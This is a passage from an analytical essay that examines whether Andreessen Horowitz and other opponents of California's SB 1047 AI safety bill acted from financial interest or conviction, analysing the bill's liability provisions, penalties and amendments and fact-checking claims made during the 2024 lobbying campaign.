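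A second test is whether the actor accepts losses for the belief. A venture firm might turn down a profitable investment, or support a rule that hurts its own portfolio. Survey answers are weak evidence. Broockman and colleagues note that even self-interested people may follow their values when their choice is unlikely to affect the result, and telling a researcher that you favour higher taxes does not raise your tax bill.

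Spending on lobbying is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 million campaign cuts a bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The campaign pays for itself if the bill would have cost the firm more than $100 million. But if the bill would cost the whole industry $500 million and the firm would bear a tenth of that, the campaign saves the firm only $5 million on average, and a purely selfish firm would leave the lobbying to others. By this reasoning, which is Olson's point about organising, a firm that pays far more than its share of the benefit gives some evidence of conviction. But the firm might also expect to deter later bills, or to win the loyalty of founders whose companies it wants to fund.

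It also helps to compare people who have the same financial stake but different beliefs, or the same beliefs but different stakes. If laboratories with similar businesses take opposite sides on a bill, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on SB 1047, their stakes alone seem a poor explanation. But no two companies have exactly the same stake. For example, a company that already tests its models thoroughly has less to lose from a law that requires testing.

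*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the general law of torts, contracts and crime can already deal with AI, and that statutes written for particular technologies tend to entrench large companies. The argument resembles Andreessen's claim that existing laws are enough, but Dickinson is a law professor, and a professor's salary doesn't depend on the price of AI shares. So a person can reach this view without an investor's stake, although that doesn't establish how any particular investor reached it.

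The fourth test is whether opposition ends when legislators remove the costly clause. Someone who cares only about money should lose interest, while someone who distrusts all AI regulation should keep opposing the bill. The test works best when the clause is expensive but accelerationists don't object to it on principle. Liability for what others do with open weights is a poor case because it could cost companies money and accelerationists also object to it on principle. Legislators also tend to change several things at once, as Wiener did in August 2024, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. And a company acting only from financial interest may keep fighting a harmless bill because it fears the next one will be worse.

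The last test is whether private statements match public ones. Wei and colleagues write that many companies which support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A mismatch shows the public position is unreliable, but it doesn't prove that money is the reason. A committed accelerationist might talk to legislators about jobs and startups because he knows they won't care about the future of intelligence. A match is weaker evidence of conviction than it seems, since people whose financial interest has shaped their beliefs will say the same thing everywhere. Private records also reach the public mostly through leaks and lawsuits, so embarrassing ones are overrepresented.

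Most of the written record is public, but it doesn't reveal much about motives. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in submissions of the same length. They may have cared less about the truth, or companies may just describe their own experience where academics cite papers. Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes doesn't by itself prove that the group has captured the regulator.

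### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how much a piece of evidence should change the odds that an actor's motive is interest rather than conviction. The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the probability of seeing the evidence if the motive is interest, divided by its probability if the motive is conviction. All the probabilities below are invented, and the starting odds are even.

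| What the actor does | Probability under interest | Probability under conviction | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the bill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| Stops opposing it once liability is removed | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 to 1 for interest |
| Keeps opposing it after liability is removed | 0.3 | 0.8 | About 2.7 to 1 for conviction |

Opposition to a bill, however loud, doesn't change the probability that an opponent is acting from financial interest, because conviction and interest make opposition equally likely. If the opponent drops the opposition once the liability clause is removed, the probability of interest rises from 50 per cent to about 78 per cent.

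The result depends heavily on the guesses. If believers also dislike liability most, perhaps half of them would stop opposing the bill once the liability provision was removed. The odds in favour of interest would then be only 1.4 to 1, or 58 per cent. The result also depends on the starting point. Someone who began by thinking conviction four times as likely as interest would end up thinking them nearly equally likely, even with the original guesses of 0.7 and 0.2.

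Multiplying the results of several tests together overstates the case if they rest on the same fact. Suppose a company's lobbyist tells a reporter that the company only ever cared about liability, and the company then drops its opposition when the liability clause is removed. The lobbyist's remark had already made the company's reversal likely, so the reversal should move the odds much less than it would have on its own.

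### What "both" could mean

An actor may have both a belief and a financial stake, and these can combine in two ways. Either motive might have been sufficient alone, so that the actor would still have opposed the bill without the other. Or both might have been necessary because neither was strong enough alone, so that the actor would not have opposed the bill if either had been missing.

| Cause of the opposition | If only the stake disappeared | If only the belief disappeared |
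|---|---|---|
| Interest alone | Opposition ends | Opposition continues |
| Conviction alone | Opposition continues | Opposition ends |
| Either sufficient | Opposition continues | Opposition continues |
| Each necessary | Opposition ends | Opposition ends |

Removing a costly clause from a bill is a rough test of motive, since it takes away an opponent's financial stake and leaves the belief. If the opposition ends, the cause could have been interest alone, or interest and conviction together if both were necessary. If it continues, the cause could be conviction alone, or both motives if either was sufficient. To tell the two remaining explanations apart in either case, an observer would need to see an investor's belief change while the stake stayed the same, which rarely happens.

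Saying that money explains some percentage of a firm's opposition can be meaningless. If belief and financial interest were each enough to cause the opposition, removing only one of them would have changed nothing. A percentage makes more sense for a firm's spending, because a believer with a financial stake may spend more than he would without one. Even then, spending depends on wealth as well as motive, since a believer without money can write an essay against a bill but can't pay for a lobbying campaign.

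## What would SB 1047 have cost laboratories and their investors?

Financial interest can explain a firm's campaign against SB 1047 only if the bill put enough of that firm's money at risk. The enrolled text, the version sent to Newsom, based the largest fine on a share of the model's training cost. The bill's other costs would have come from delay, court orders, audits and lawsuits, and estimating these takes some guesswork. Investors' losses would have been indirect, depending on which companies they owned and how the bill changed the value of those companies.

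### Who could sue, and for what

Under the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed, a developer's main duty was to take "reasonable care". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, calls this the most common standard in tort law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similarly powerful laboratories, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A laboratory that did what its competitors did would have had a fair defence, though the bill made these factors "relevant but not conclusive". The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not mention care, so a careful developer that misjudged the risk might still have broken it.

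Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these rules. The bill gave members of the public no right to sue, although an employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction.

| What the Attorney General could seek | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty from a developer | A violation from January 2026 that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for later violations |
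| Civil penalty from a cloud provider or auditor | A breach of its own duties | $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million for related violations |
| Injunction | A violation, subject to the state's general rules on injunctions | None |
| Damages, including punitive damages | A violation, subject to the state's general rules on damages | None |

A developer whose violation led to a single injury could have owed the full percentage, because the penalty clause did not repeat the critical-harm threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The Attorney General could have fined a laboratory for failing to write its protocol only if the failure caused harm or an imminent threat. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* applies the harm condition to civil actions in general, but the enrolled text applies it only to penalties. The difference matters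 little in practice because, as Calvin notes, California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

### What the amendments took away

Earlier versions would have cost developers more. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it in February, barred a developer from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. In April the Legislature made that assessment optional and renamed the result a "limited duty exemption". By 3 July the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had dropped the exemption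 and the ban on training and added its $100 million threshold.

| | February 2024 | July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum training cost | None | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance, short of full certainty | Reasonable care |
| Largest penalty | 10%, then 30%, of development cost without labour | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | The same as in July |
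| Harm needed for a penalty | No | No | Yes, or an imminent threat |
| Perjury | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency and the Attorney General |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2028 | Every year from 2026 |

An executive who committed perjury in signing the certificate would have personally risked prison, which the campaign against the bill emphasized. After the August amendments, the executive would instead sign an ordinary statement of compliance, which California's existing law on false documents still covered.

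The August amendments also removed a requirement that developers and cloud providers publish a uniform price schedule. The rule had little to do with safety and would have made it hard to offer a large customer a private discount. The final text no longer listed deletion of a model's weights among the remedies a court could order, though a judge could still grant "any other relief" that seemed appropriate.

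The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass the Assembly. The amendments saved developers money by removing the Frontier Model Division, which could have charged them fees to cover its costs. But they also added costs by starting annual audits two years earlier and requiring developers to publish redacted versions of protocols and audit reports that they previously would have had to give only to the state.

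### Responsibility for other people's copies

The bill's rules on modified copies determined how liable a developer would be for what others did with its model. Under the February version, the original developer kept its duties no matter how much someone else changed the model, because the definition of a derivative excluded only "entirely independently trained" models. By July, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. The final text added a $10 million minimum for the cost of that fine-tuning.

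The meaning of these numbers in dollars depends on the price of computing. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million, and 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning cost $30 million. At that price the final rules would have worked like this:

| What somebody did with a covered model | Status of the result | Who had the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it unchanged | Derivative | Original developer |
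| Fine-tuned it for $10 million or less | Not on the list of derivatives | Unclear |
| Fine-tuned it for between $10 million and $30 million | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tuned it for more than $30 million | New covered model | Whoever fine-tuned it |

The second row looks like a drafting mistake. Someone could strip the safeguards from an open model for far less than $10 million, and a court that read the list literally would not have counted the resulting copy as a derivative. Calvin presents the floor as protection for small developers who adapt a model, and he doesn't suggest that it was meant to excuse the model's original developer. A court could have held that developer liable anyway, because the bill also covered harm that the covered model itself "materially enabled".

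The bill limited this responsibility to harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model caused or materially enabled. So if a terrorist could have carried out an attack equally well without the model, the developer would not have been liable. Calvin says the sponsors intended this to match ordinary tort law.

### What negligence law already required

AI developers could be sued even without SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Under this rule, victims can sue for injuries of any size, and their damages are not capped at a percentage of compute cost. The bill left these rights in place, so its cost to a laboratory was whatever it added to the cost of existing law.

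Under ordinary negligence law, a company whose product a criminal has misused can argue that it had no duty to prevent the crime, or that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. These arguments often fail when the crime was foreseeable, but they make the outcome uncertain. SB 1047 would have established that developers had such a duty to the public, at least in cases brought by the Attorney General. It would also have let the state act before anyone was hurt, whereas negligence law usually applies only after an injury.

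The bill would also have given victims' lawyers evidence, because they could have compared a laboratory's published protocol and audit report with what it actually did. California courts may presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury that the law was meant to prevent, so a breach of SB 1047 might have helped private plaintiffs who could not sue under the bill itself. Developers could not have passed liability under the bill to their customers by contract, because it would have made such terms void.

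A laboratory that thought itself careful had less to fear from the bill, and some might have welcomed a written standard to cite in court. But a company's lawyers would still have noticed that the bill made the company more likely to lose if it was sued.

### The price of a violation

Under SB 1047, a laboratory's first violation could have cost it up to 10 per cent of the value of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, and each later violation up to 30 per cent. For the cheapest covered model, at $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. For a billion-dollar model, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill did not define how to count violations, so a single disaster that followed from several breaches might have led to more than one penalty.

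The penalties would have been trivial for the richest developers. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, or nearly $19 million an hour, so the $15 million penalty would have been less than an hour's revenue and the $45 million penalty less than two and a half hours'. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue that year at about $3.7 billion. The penalties would have been 0.4 per cent and 1.2 per cent of that, noticeable for a company losing money but hardly a threat to it.

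Delay could easily have cost more. OpenAI's $3.7 billion in annual sales comes to about $310 million a month. If waiting a month to release a new model cost it a tenth of a month's sales, it would lose $31 million, twice the maximum first penalty. If it cost half a month's sales, it would lose $155 million. It is hard to say how much delay the bill would have caused. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, said the bill codified commitments that the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. If they were keeping those commitments, most of the testing would have happened anyway. An injunction would have cost much more, since it could have kept a finished model off the market for as long as the order lasted.

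Audits and paperwork look cheap by comparison. Even an audit costing $5 million a year, a deliberately high guess, would be a thirtieth of the cost of training the $150 million model. The staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

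Damages could have cost laboratories far more than penalties. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of contributing to a disaster that does $500 million of damage, and that the Attorney General always wins the resulting case. The expected penalty is 1 per cent of $15 million, or $150,000 a year. Suppose also that victims would have a 30 per cent chance of recovering their losses under ordinary negligence law, and that the bill's duties and records would raise this to 60 per cent. The added expected damages are 1 per cent of 30 per cent of $500 million, or $1.5 million a year. That is ten times the expected penalty but far below the cost of a month's delay.

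A laboratory that opposed the bill for financial reasons was probably more worried about its release schedule or lawsuits than about fines. The bill's costs would also have fallen mainly on future models. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model of summer 2024, well under the bill's threshold.

### What the investors owned

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Andreessen Horowitz, which managed $42 billion, and Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that takes small stakes in very young companies, both owned part of OpenAI. Neither stake gave its owner control, and the article doesn't give their sizes. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in four other AI model developers, according to company announcements and press reports of the funding rounds.

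| Developer | Andreessen Horowitz's investment | Where SB 1047 stood |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Led a $150 million round, March 2023 | Not yet written |
| OpenAI | Bought shares, April 2023 | Not yet written |
| Mistral | Led a €385 million round, December 2023 | Two months before introduction |
| xAI | Joined a $6 billion round, May 2024 | Senate had just passed it |
| Safe Superintelligence | Joined a $1 billion round, September 2024 | Awaiting Newsom's decision |

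Character.AI, which made chatbots with invented personalities, was not an obvious candidate for a $100 million training run. The other four were either training very large models or had raised enough money to train one. Being French would not have exempted Mistral, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California.

Andreessen's firm already had stakes in AI companies when he published his 2023 essays. It invested in Character.AI three months before *Why AI Will Save the World* came out, and in OpenAI two months before.

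A venture firm mostly invests other people's money, typically charging them an annual fee and keeping about a fifth of the profits. In a hypothetical example, if Andreessen Horowitz's funds had held $1 billion of shares in covered developers and SB 1047 had reduced their value by 2 per cent, the funds would have lost $20 million, of which the firm's own loss would have been about $4 million. But weaker results also make the next fund harder to raise, and Andreessen Horowitz had raised $7.2 billion in April 2024 alone.

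### Indirect ways to lose money

Investors could also lose money through companies that the bill didn't regulate. Many startups build products on open models, which they can run on their own servers without paying the developer. Suppose a startup spends $1 million a year running an open model and would pay $2 million for an equivalent closed service. If SB 1047 led developers to stop releasing weights, the startup would lose $1 million a year. A fund that owned 15 per cent of it would bear $150,000 of that loss, and a fund that owned 15 per cent of 100 such startups would bear $15 million a year. That equals the maximum penalty for a first violation involving the $150 million model.

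Startups would have lost access to free models only if developers had withheld them, which the bill did not require. Investors would also have recovered some of the loss, because startups that stop using free models buy more from companies like OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz owned part of OpenAI. Mistral, which released many of its models openly, would have lost out. The net effect on Andreessen Horowitz is uncertain, but with hundreds of software startups and a small share of OpenAI, it would probably have lost more than it gained.

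Venture funds make money by selling their shares, often when a large technology company buys the startup. If SB 1047 had made Google or Meta poorer or more cautious, they might have bought fewer startups or paid less for them. The effect would probably have been weak, because buying a startup whose models fell below the threshold would have added no duties under the bill, and large companies kept making deals while it was pending. In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. The deal reportedly valued the company at $2.5 billion for its investors, up from $1 billion when Andreessen Horowitz led its funding round.

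The fear that SB 1047 would lead to stricter laws is harder to dismiss. The venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA (2024), warned the Assembly on 6 August that inconsistent state laws would fragment American regulation, and that compliance burdens small teams most. The committee's staff had a good answer to the second point, since no agency could lower the $100 million minimum and only a future law could change it. But investors who feared a precedent were worried about such a law, in California or elsewhere. If SB 1047 had added a 20 per cent chance of stricter rules that would cut the value of AI startups by 5 per cent, it would have reduced their value by 1 per cent on average. The association counted $31 billion of venture investment in Californian AI startups in 2024 up to its letter, and 1 per cent of that is $310 million.

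Both probabilities are invented, and an investor who trusted legislators more would choose lower ones. Measuring the financial stake therefore requires assuming something about the investor's beliefs. Someone who thinks, as Andreessen does, that small regulations inevitably grow will honestly calculate a larger loss from the same bill than someone who thinks legislators will stop there.

The association's letter quotes a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability and a penalty based on development cost without labour, both of which the July text had already replaced. An organisation worried mainly about the size of the fine would presumably have checked how the current version calculated it. The old wording suggests that the association opposed the idea of such a law more than its particular terms, which fits either a principled objection or a fear of precedent.

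### Small stakes and large winners

Nearly all the companies in a venture portfolio were far below the bill's threshold. Figures that the NVCA used to argue the opposite support this. More than 850 Californian AI startups raised $31 billion in 2024, an average of about $36 million each. A typical startup could not have trained a covered model even if it had spent everything it raised that year on computing. On this view, the investors' direct stake was small, and those who talked of protecting startups either misunderstood the bill or misrepresented it.

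The money was spread less evenly than the average suggests. xAI's $6 billion round was equal to nearly a fifth of that $31 billion. Returns are even more uneven. Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds, found that about 6 per cent of the deals in its records produced about 60 per cent of the total returns. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Ten fail, eight return the original $5 million, one returns $60 million, and one returns $200 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $300 million, and two-thirds of the $300 million came from a single company. If that company is a frontier developer and a law cuts its value by 10 per cent, the fund loses $20 million, a tenth of its whole profit, even though the law covers only one of its 20 companies.

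This shows that a few regulated holdings could matter a great deal, but not that SB 1047 would have damaged them. The assumed 10 per cent loss is doubtful. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion in early 2024, and a $15 million penalty would have been about 0.02 per cent of that. A 10 per cent loss would have been at least $8 billion, far more than any fine under the bill. A long injunction might cause a loss that large, as might a series of stricter laws or a disaster so bad that ordinary negligence law would have ruined the company anyway.

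Andreessen Horowitz's investments in two frontier developers suggest that it did not expect losses on that scale. It joined xAI's round days after the Senate passed SB 1047, when the bill still included a perjury provision and allowed penalties without any harm. Its investment in Safe Superintelligence became public in early September, after both houses had passed the final text and before Newsom vetoed it. The partners may have been confident of a veto, or they may have expected AI companies to grow so fast that the law would hardly matter.

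## What did Andreessen Horowitz do to defeat SB 1047?

Andreessen Horowitz joined the opposition to SB 1047 late. The Senate had already passed the bill when it reached the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on 18 June 2024. The committee's staff listed 19 organisations that opposed it outright. Most were trade associations, and neither Andreessen Horowitz nor the startup accelerator Y Combinator was among them. By 1 July both firms were campaigning hard enough that Senator Wiener wrote them a public rebuttal.

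### The campaign, June to September 2024

On 19 June, the firm published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its general partners, Anjney Midha (2024). Midha said the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors. He asked people to read the bill, post about it online and, if they lived in California, phone their Assembly member before the vote in August.

Y Combinator organised a letter the same month. About 140 AI startups signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that the signatories objected to liability for other people's misuse, to a compute threshold that might soon look arbitrary, and to the advantage they thought companies outside California would gain.

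By early July Andreessen Horowitz had launched a website, stopsb1047.com, which gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. Transformer quoted its claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that the firm also hired one of Governor Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. The choice of lobbyist suggests the firm was already thinking about a veto.

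Wiener (2024) answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and had asked Y Combinator for comments that year, so at least Y Combinator had no reason to be surprised. He invited both firms to propose amendments and said that neither had sent a detailed proposal.

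Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm disclosed that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. It asked Wiener to reconsider the perjury clause and promised to work with him, but proposed no wording of its own. Midha had already said there should be "zero liability at the model layer", which left the two sides little to negotiate.

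Roll Call (2024) reported that Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom on X after the veto for choosing "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute". The firm was pleased to see the bill die even though Wiener had already removed much of what it had complained about, including the perjury clause, the new regulator and penalties for violations that caused no harm. This is slight evidence of conviction, but the bill still held developers responsible for some modified copies of their models, which conflicted with the firm's principles and threatened its investments.

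### Could a developer go to jail?

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and some of the disputed claims were true of one version but not the next. Midha and the startups were discussing the 5 June version.

The signatories of Y Combinator's letter made the most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The 5 June text did not make it a crime to fail to foresee misuse, but it did require developers to make several statements to the state under penalty of perjury. In one of them, a senior officer had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities each year and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to contain them. A developer that claimed an exemption by honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30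 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

Wiener called the claim "categorically false", since perjury requires a person to lie knowingly. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the officers would be swearing to judgements, such as how large a harm a model might "reasonably" cause, and that a prosecutor could later fault them for leaving out a severe but unlikely outcome. It also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements useless.

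The second point is a good one, and the problem is familiar from the risk sections of share prospectuses. The first also has some merit. California law treats an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood, so an officer who signed without checking had reason to worry. But someone who honestly believed the statement would have had a defence. From the New World, which opposed the bill, quotes a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the wider perjury offence might cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in incarceration. That estimate was for jailing people who lie, not developers who fail to foresee misuse.

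Andreessen Horowitz described the risk of jail under SB 1047 accurately in one place and overstated it in another, while Y Combinator's description was false. In the introduction to Midha's interview, the firm correctly said that a developer could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency. Midha then overstated the danger considerably by saying that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin just to advance the state of the art".

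### Must a developer prove a negative?

Midha also said that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous purposes in the bill. This was false when he published it. The February version came closest to his description, exempting developers from most of the duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Legislators had since replaced that standard with "reasonable assurance", as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained, and the 5 June text added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The exemption was also optional, and a developer that couldn't give the assurance could still train a model if it followed the safety rules.

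R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* repeated the mistake when it told legislators that the exemption would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models.

But the underlying worry was reasonable. A developer claiming the exemption had to consider what the model might do after strangers modified it, and to do this before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The privacy committee's staff also found the timing confusing, and the committee's amendments of 20 June removed the exemption.

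The staff supported the bill but had a deeper doubt about modified copies. Under their amendments, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that made a model subject to the bill. The staff noted that OpenAI's customers could change a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). They compared this with leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across such a range of modifications.

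Midha compared the rule to blaming a carmaker for every crash by a driver who had modified the car. He exaggerated, because the bill covered only mass casualties and comparable disasters, but he was right that a developer would have been responsible for some of what other people did to its model.

### Did the bill hit startups?

The 5 June text already contained the $100 million threshold, and Wiener said startups didn't spend that much. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many did, including several it had funded, because they had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. This compared a company's whole budget with the cost of a single training run. The firm also used the word "startup" broadly, since few people would call xAI, one of its investments, a small business.

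The firm also argued that the thresholds would soon catch everybody. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number the law covered would at least triple within a year. But the 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to people fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations, the threshold for new models, so by his account the count should have started at zero. The firm did have a point about the trend. It cited an estimate that the computation used in training grew 4.1 times a year. At that rate a model the size of Meta's largest, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would have a successor above 10^26 in about eight months, though it would probably have come from another large company like Meta.

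Midha argued that better algorithms would let smaller models match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations, and that the threshold would therefore "quickly expand" to cover them. But if developers need fewer operations to reach a given ability, more capable models fall below a fixed threshold, and the bill would cover too few of them. His interviewer's comparison with the Apple Macintosh G4, a 1990s desktop that a rule based on computing power would once have treated as a national security threat, has the same weakness, because cheaper computing would have made it harder for a model to reach the bill's $100 million minimum training cost.

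Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. That was false, because only someone who trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds counted as its developer. A better complaint was that the July 2024 text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning and let the new regulator set whatever computing threshold it thought right from 2027. Since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, the regulator might well have chosen a low threshold, which would have made small companies developers with all the duties of a large laboratory. The $10 million minimum that Wiener added in August largely met this objection.

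### Did the large companies want it?

Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies with "armies of lawyers" would shape its definitions to suit themselves. But in early July no large technology company had publicly supported the bill. Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, IBM opposed it outright, and Meta had raised concerns, according to Transformer. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did, though members don't necessarily agree with every position their trade groups take. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill only in August, after the amendments.

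The claim was therefore false as an account of what incumbents wanted. It was also a weak prediction of who would gain, since the bill exempted the smaller rivals it was supposed to crush. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that included some of those incumbents, made the subtler argument that the bill's lighter rules for models built on existing ones would discourage people from training new models from scratch, and so would entrench the largest developers.

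### The kill switch and some smaller disputes

Opponents also said that the shutdown requirement amounted to a ban on open models. Wiener replied that it had never covered copies outside the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz objected that this exception applied only to "derivatives", and that developers had to be able to shut down covered models wherever they were. This was a fair criticism of the drafting, but it was wrong about the bill's effect, because the bill defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. The developer would therefore have had no duty to shut down a copy that someone else had downloaded and controlled.

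The firm added that a kill switch might let hackers in. The privacy committee had already amended the bill so that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware running the model instead of the model itself. Open developers had a better reason to dislike the bill, which made them responsible for other people's copies of their models.

Neither side was always accurate about the rest of the bill:

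| Claim | The text at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator: the bill might cover Google's search algorithm | It covered only models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | False |
| Midha: nobody knew whether training costs included salaries and data | It counted only computing power, at average cloud prices | Mostly false |
| Andreessen Horowitz: the bill required no connection with California | Its definition of a developer mentioned none | Fair |
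| Wiener: the state could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred | The state could also act on an imminent threat, and a penalty required no harm | False |

Wiener had said that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so nobody could escape it by moving to Texas. Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out in a letter that the June definition did not include that condition. But the firm also argued in the letter that the bill burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it was unconstitutional, and that a developer could avoid those burdens by moving out of state, two claims that are hard to reconcile.

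Nearly all the firm's mistakes made the bill look worse, and it had erred in its own favour before. In November 2023 it told President Biden in an open letter that researchers had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, a claim that one of its partners, Martin Casado, later retracted. Lovely thinks the bill's opponents chose "their personal profits" over the truth. Carelessness explains some of the mistakes, since several claims would have been more accurate about an earlier draft. Some of the others are the kind people make when they badly want to win an argument, and a sincere accelerationist wants to win as much as an investor does.

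### Who else opposed the bill

Eight Democratic members of the House from California asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed the Assembly. The Los Angeles Times named them as Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that methods for testing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on extreme scenarios while ignoring misinformation and deepfakes. The second complaint resembles Midha's remark that the real threats were phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, but many people who want more regulation of AI share that view, so the resemblance doesn't show that the firm was behind the letter.

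The members also wrote that companies would have to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, told Lovely that this was wrong. On 20 June, eight weeks before the members wrote, the privacy committee had changed the requirement from following the guidance to considering it.

House Science Committee Democrats made a more substantial argument in a separate letter to Robert Rivas, the Assembly's speaker. If California restricted the release of open models, they argued, somebody could release them in another state and Californians could still download them, so the bill would do little to stop a person trying to build a weapon. This objection applies to almost any state law on open models, and the usual response is to call for a federal law.

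Some of these opponents relied on each other. Nancy Pelosi cited the House members and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce referred Newsom to statements by Lofgren and Khanna. Newsom's mail would therefore have contained fewer independent judgements than its many signatures suggested.

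Li wrote in *Fortune* that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community" but, according to Lovely, didn't disclose that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her $1 billion AI company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found the same omission in a later paper Li co-wrote, which called for a high standard of evidence before governments impose strict AI rules. Five of that paper's 17 authors, including Li, had commercial affiliations that it left out, and one was a vice president of AI research at Meta. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Li's investor doesn't make her view insincere, and she may well have held it without the money, but her article can't be used to show that the case against the bill was independent of investors.

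Better evidence comes from opponents with nothing obvious to gain. Lovely, a critic of the campaign, says that Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, who both write about AI policy, criticized the bill in good faith. Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, remained unpersuaded after the August amendments. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that Mozilla's representative thought lawmakers should deal with harms as they arise. Mozilla publishes open-source software, so it had a financial interest in the outcome, but a much smaller one than a venture fund's.

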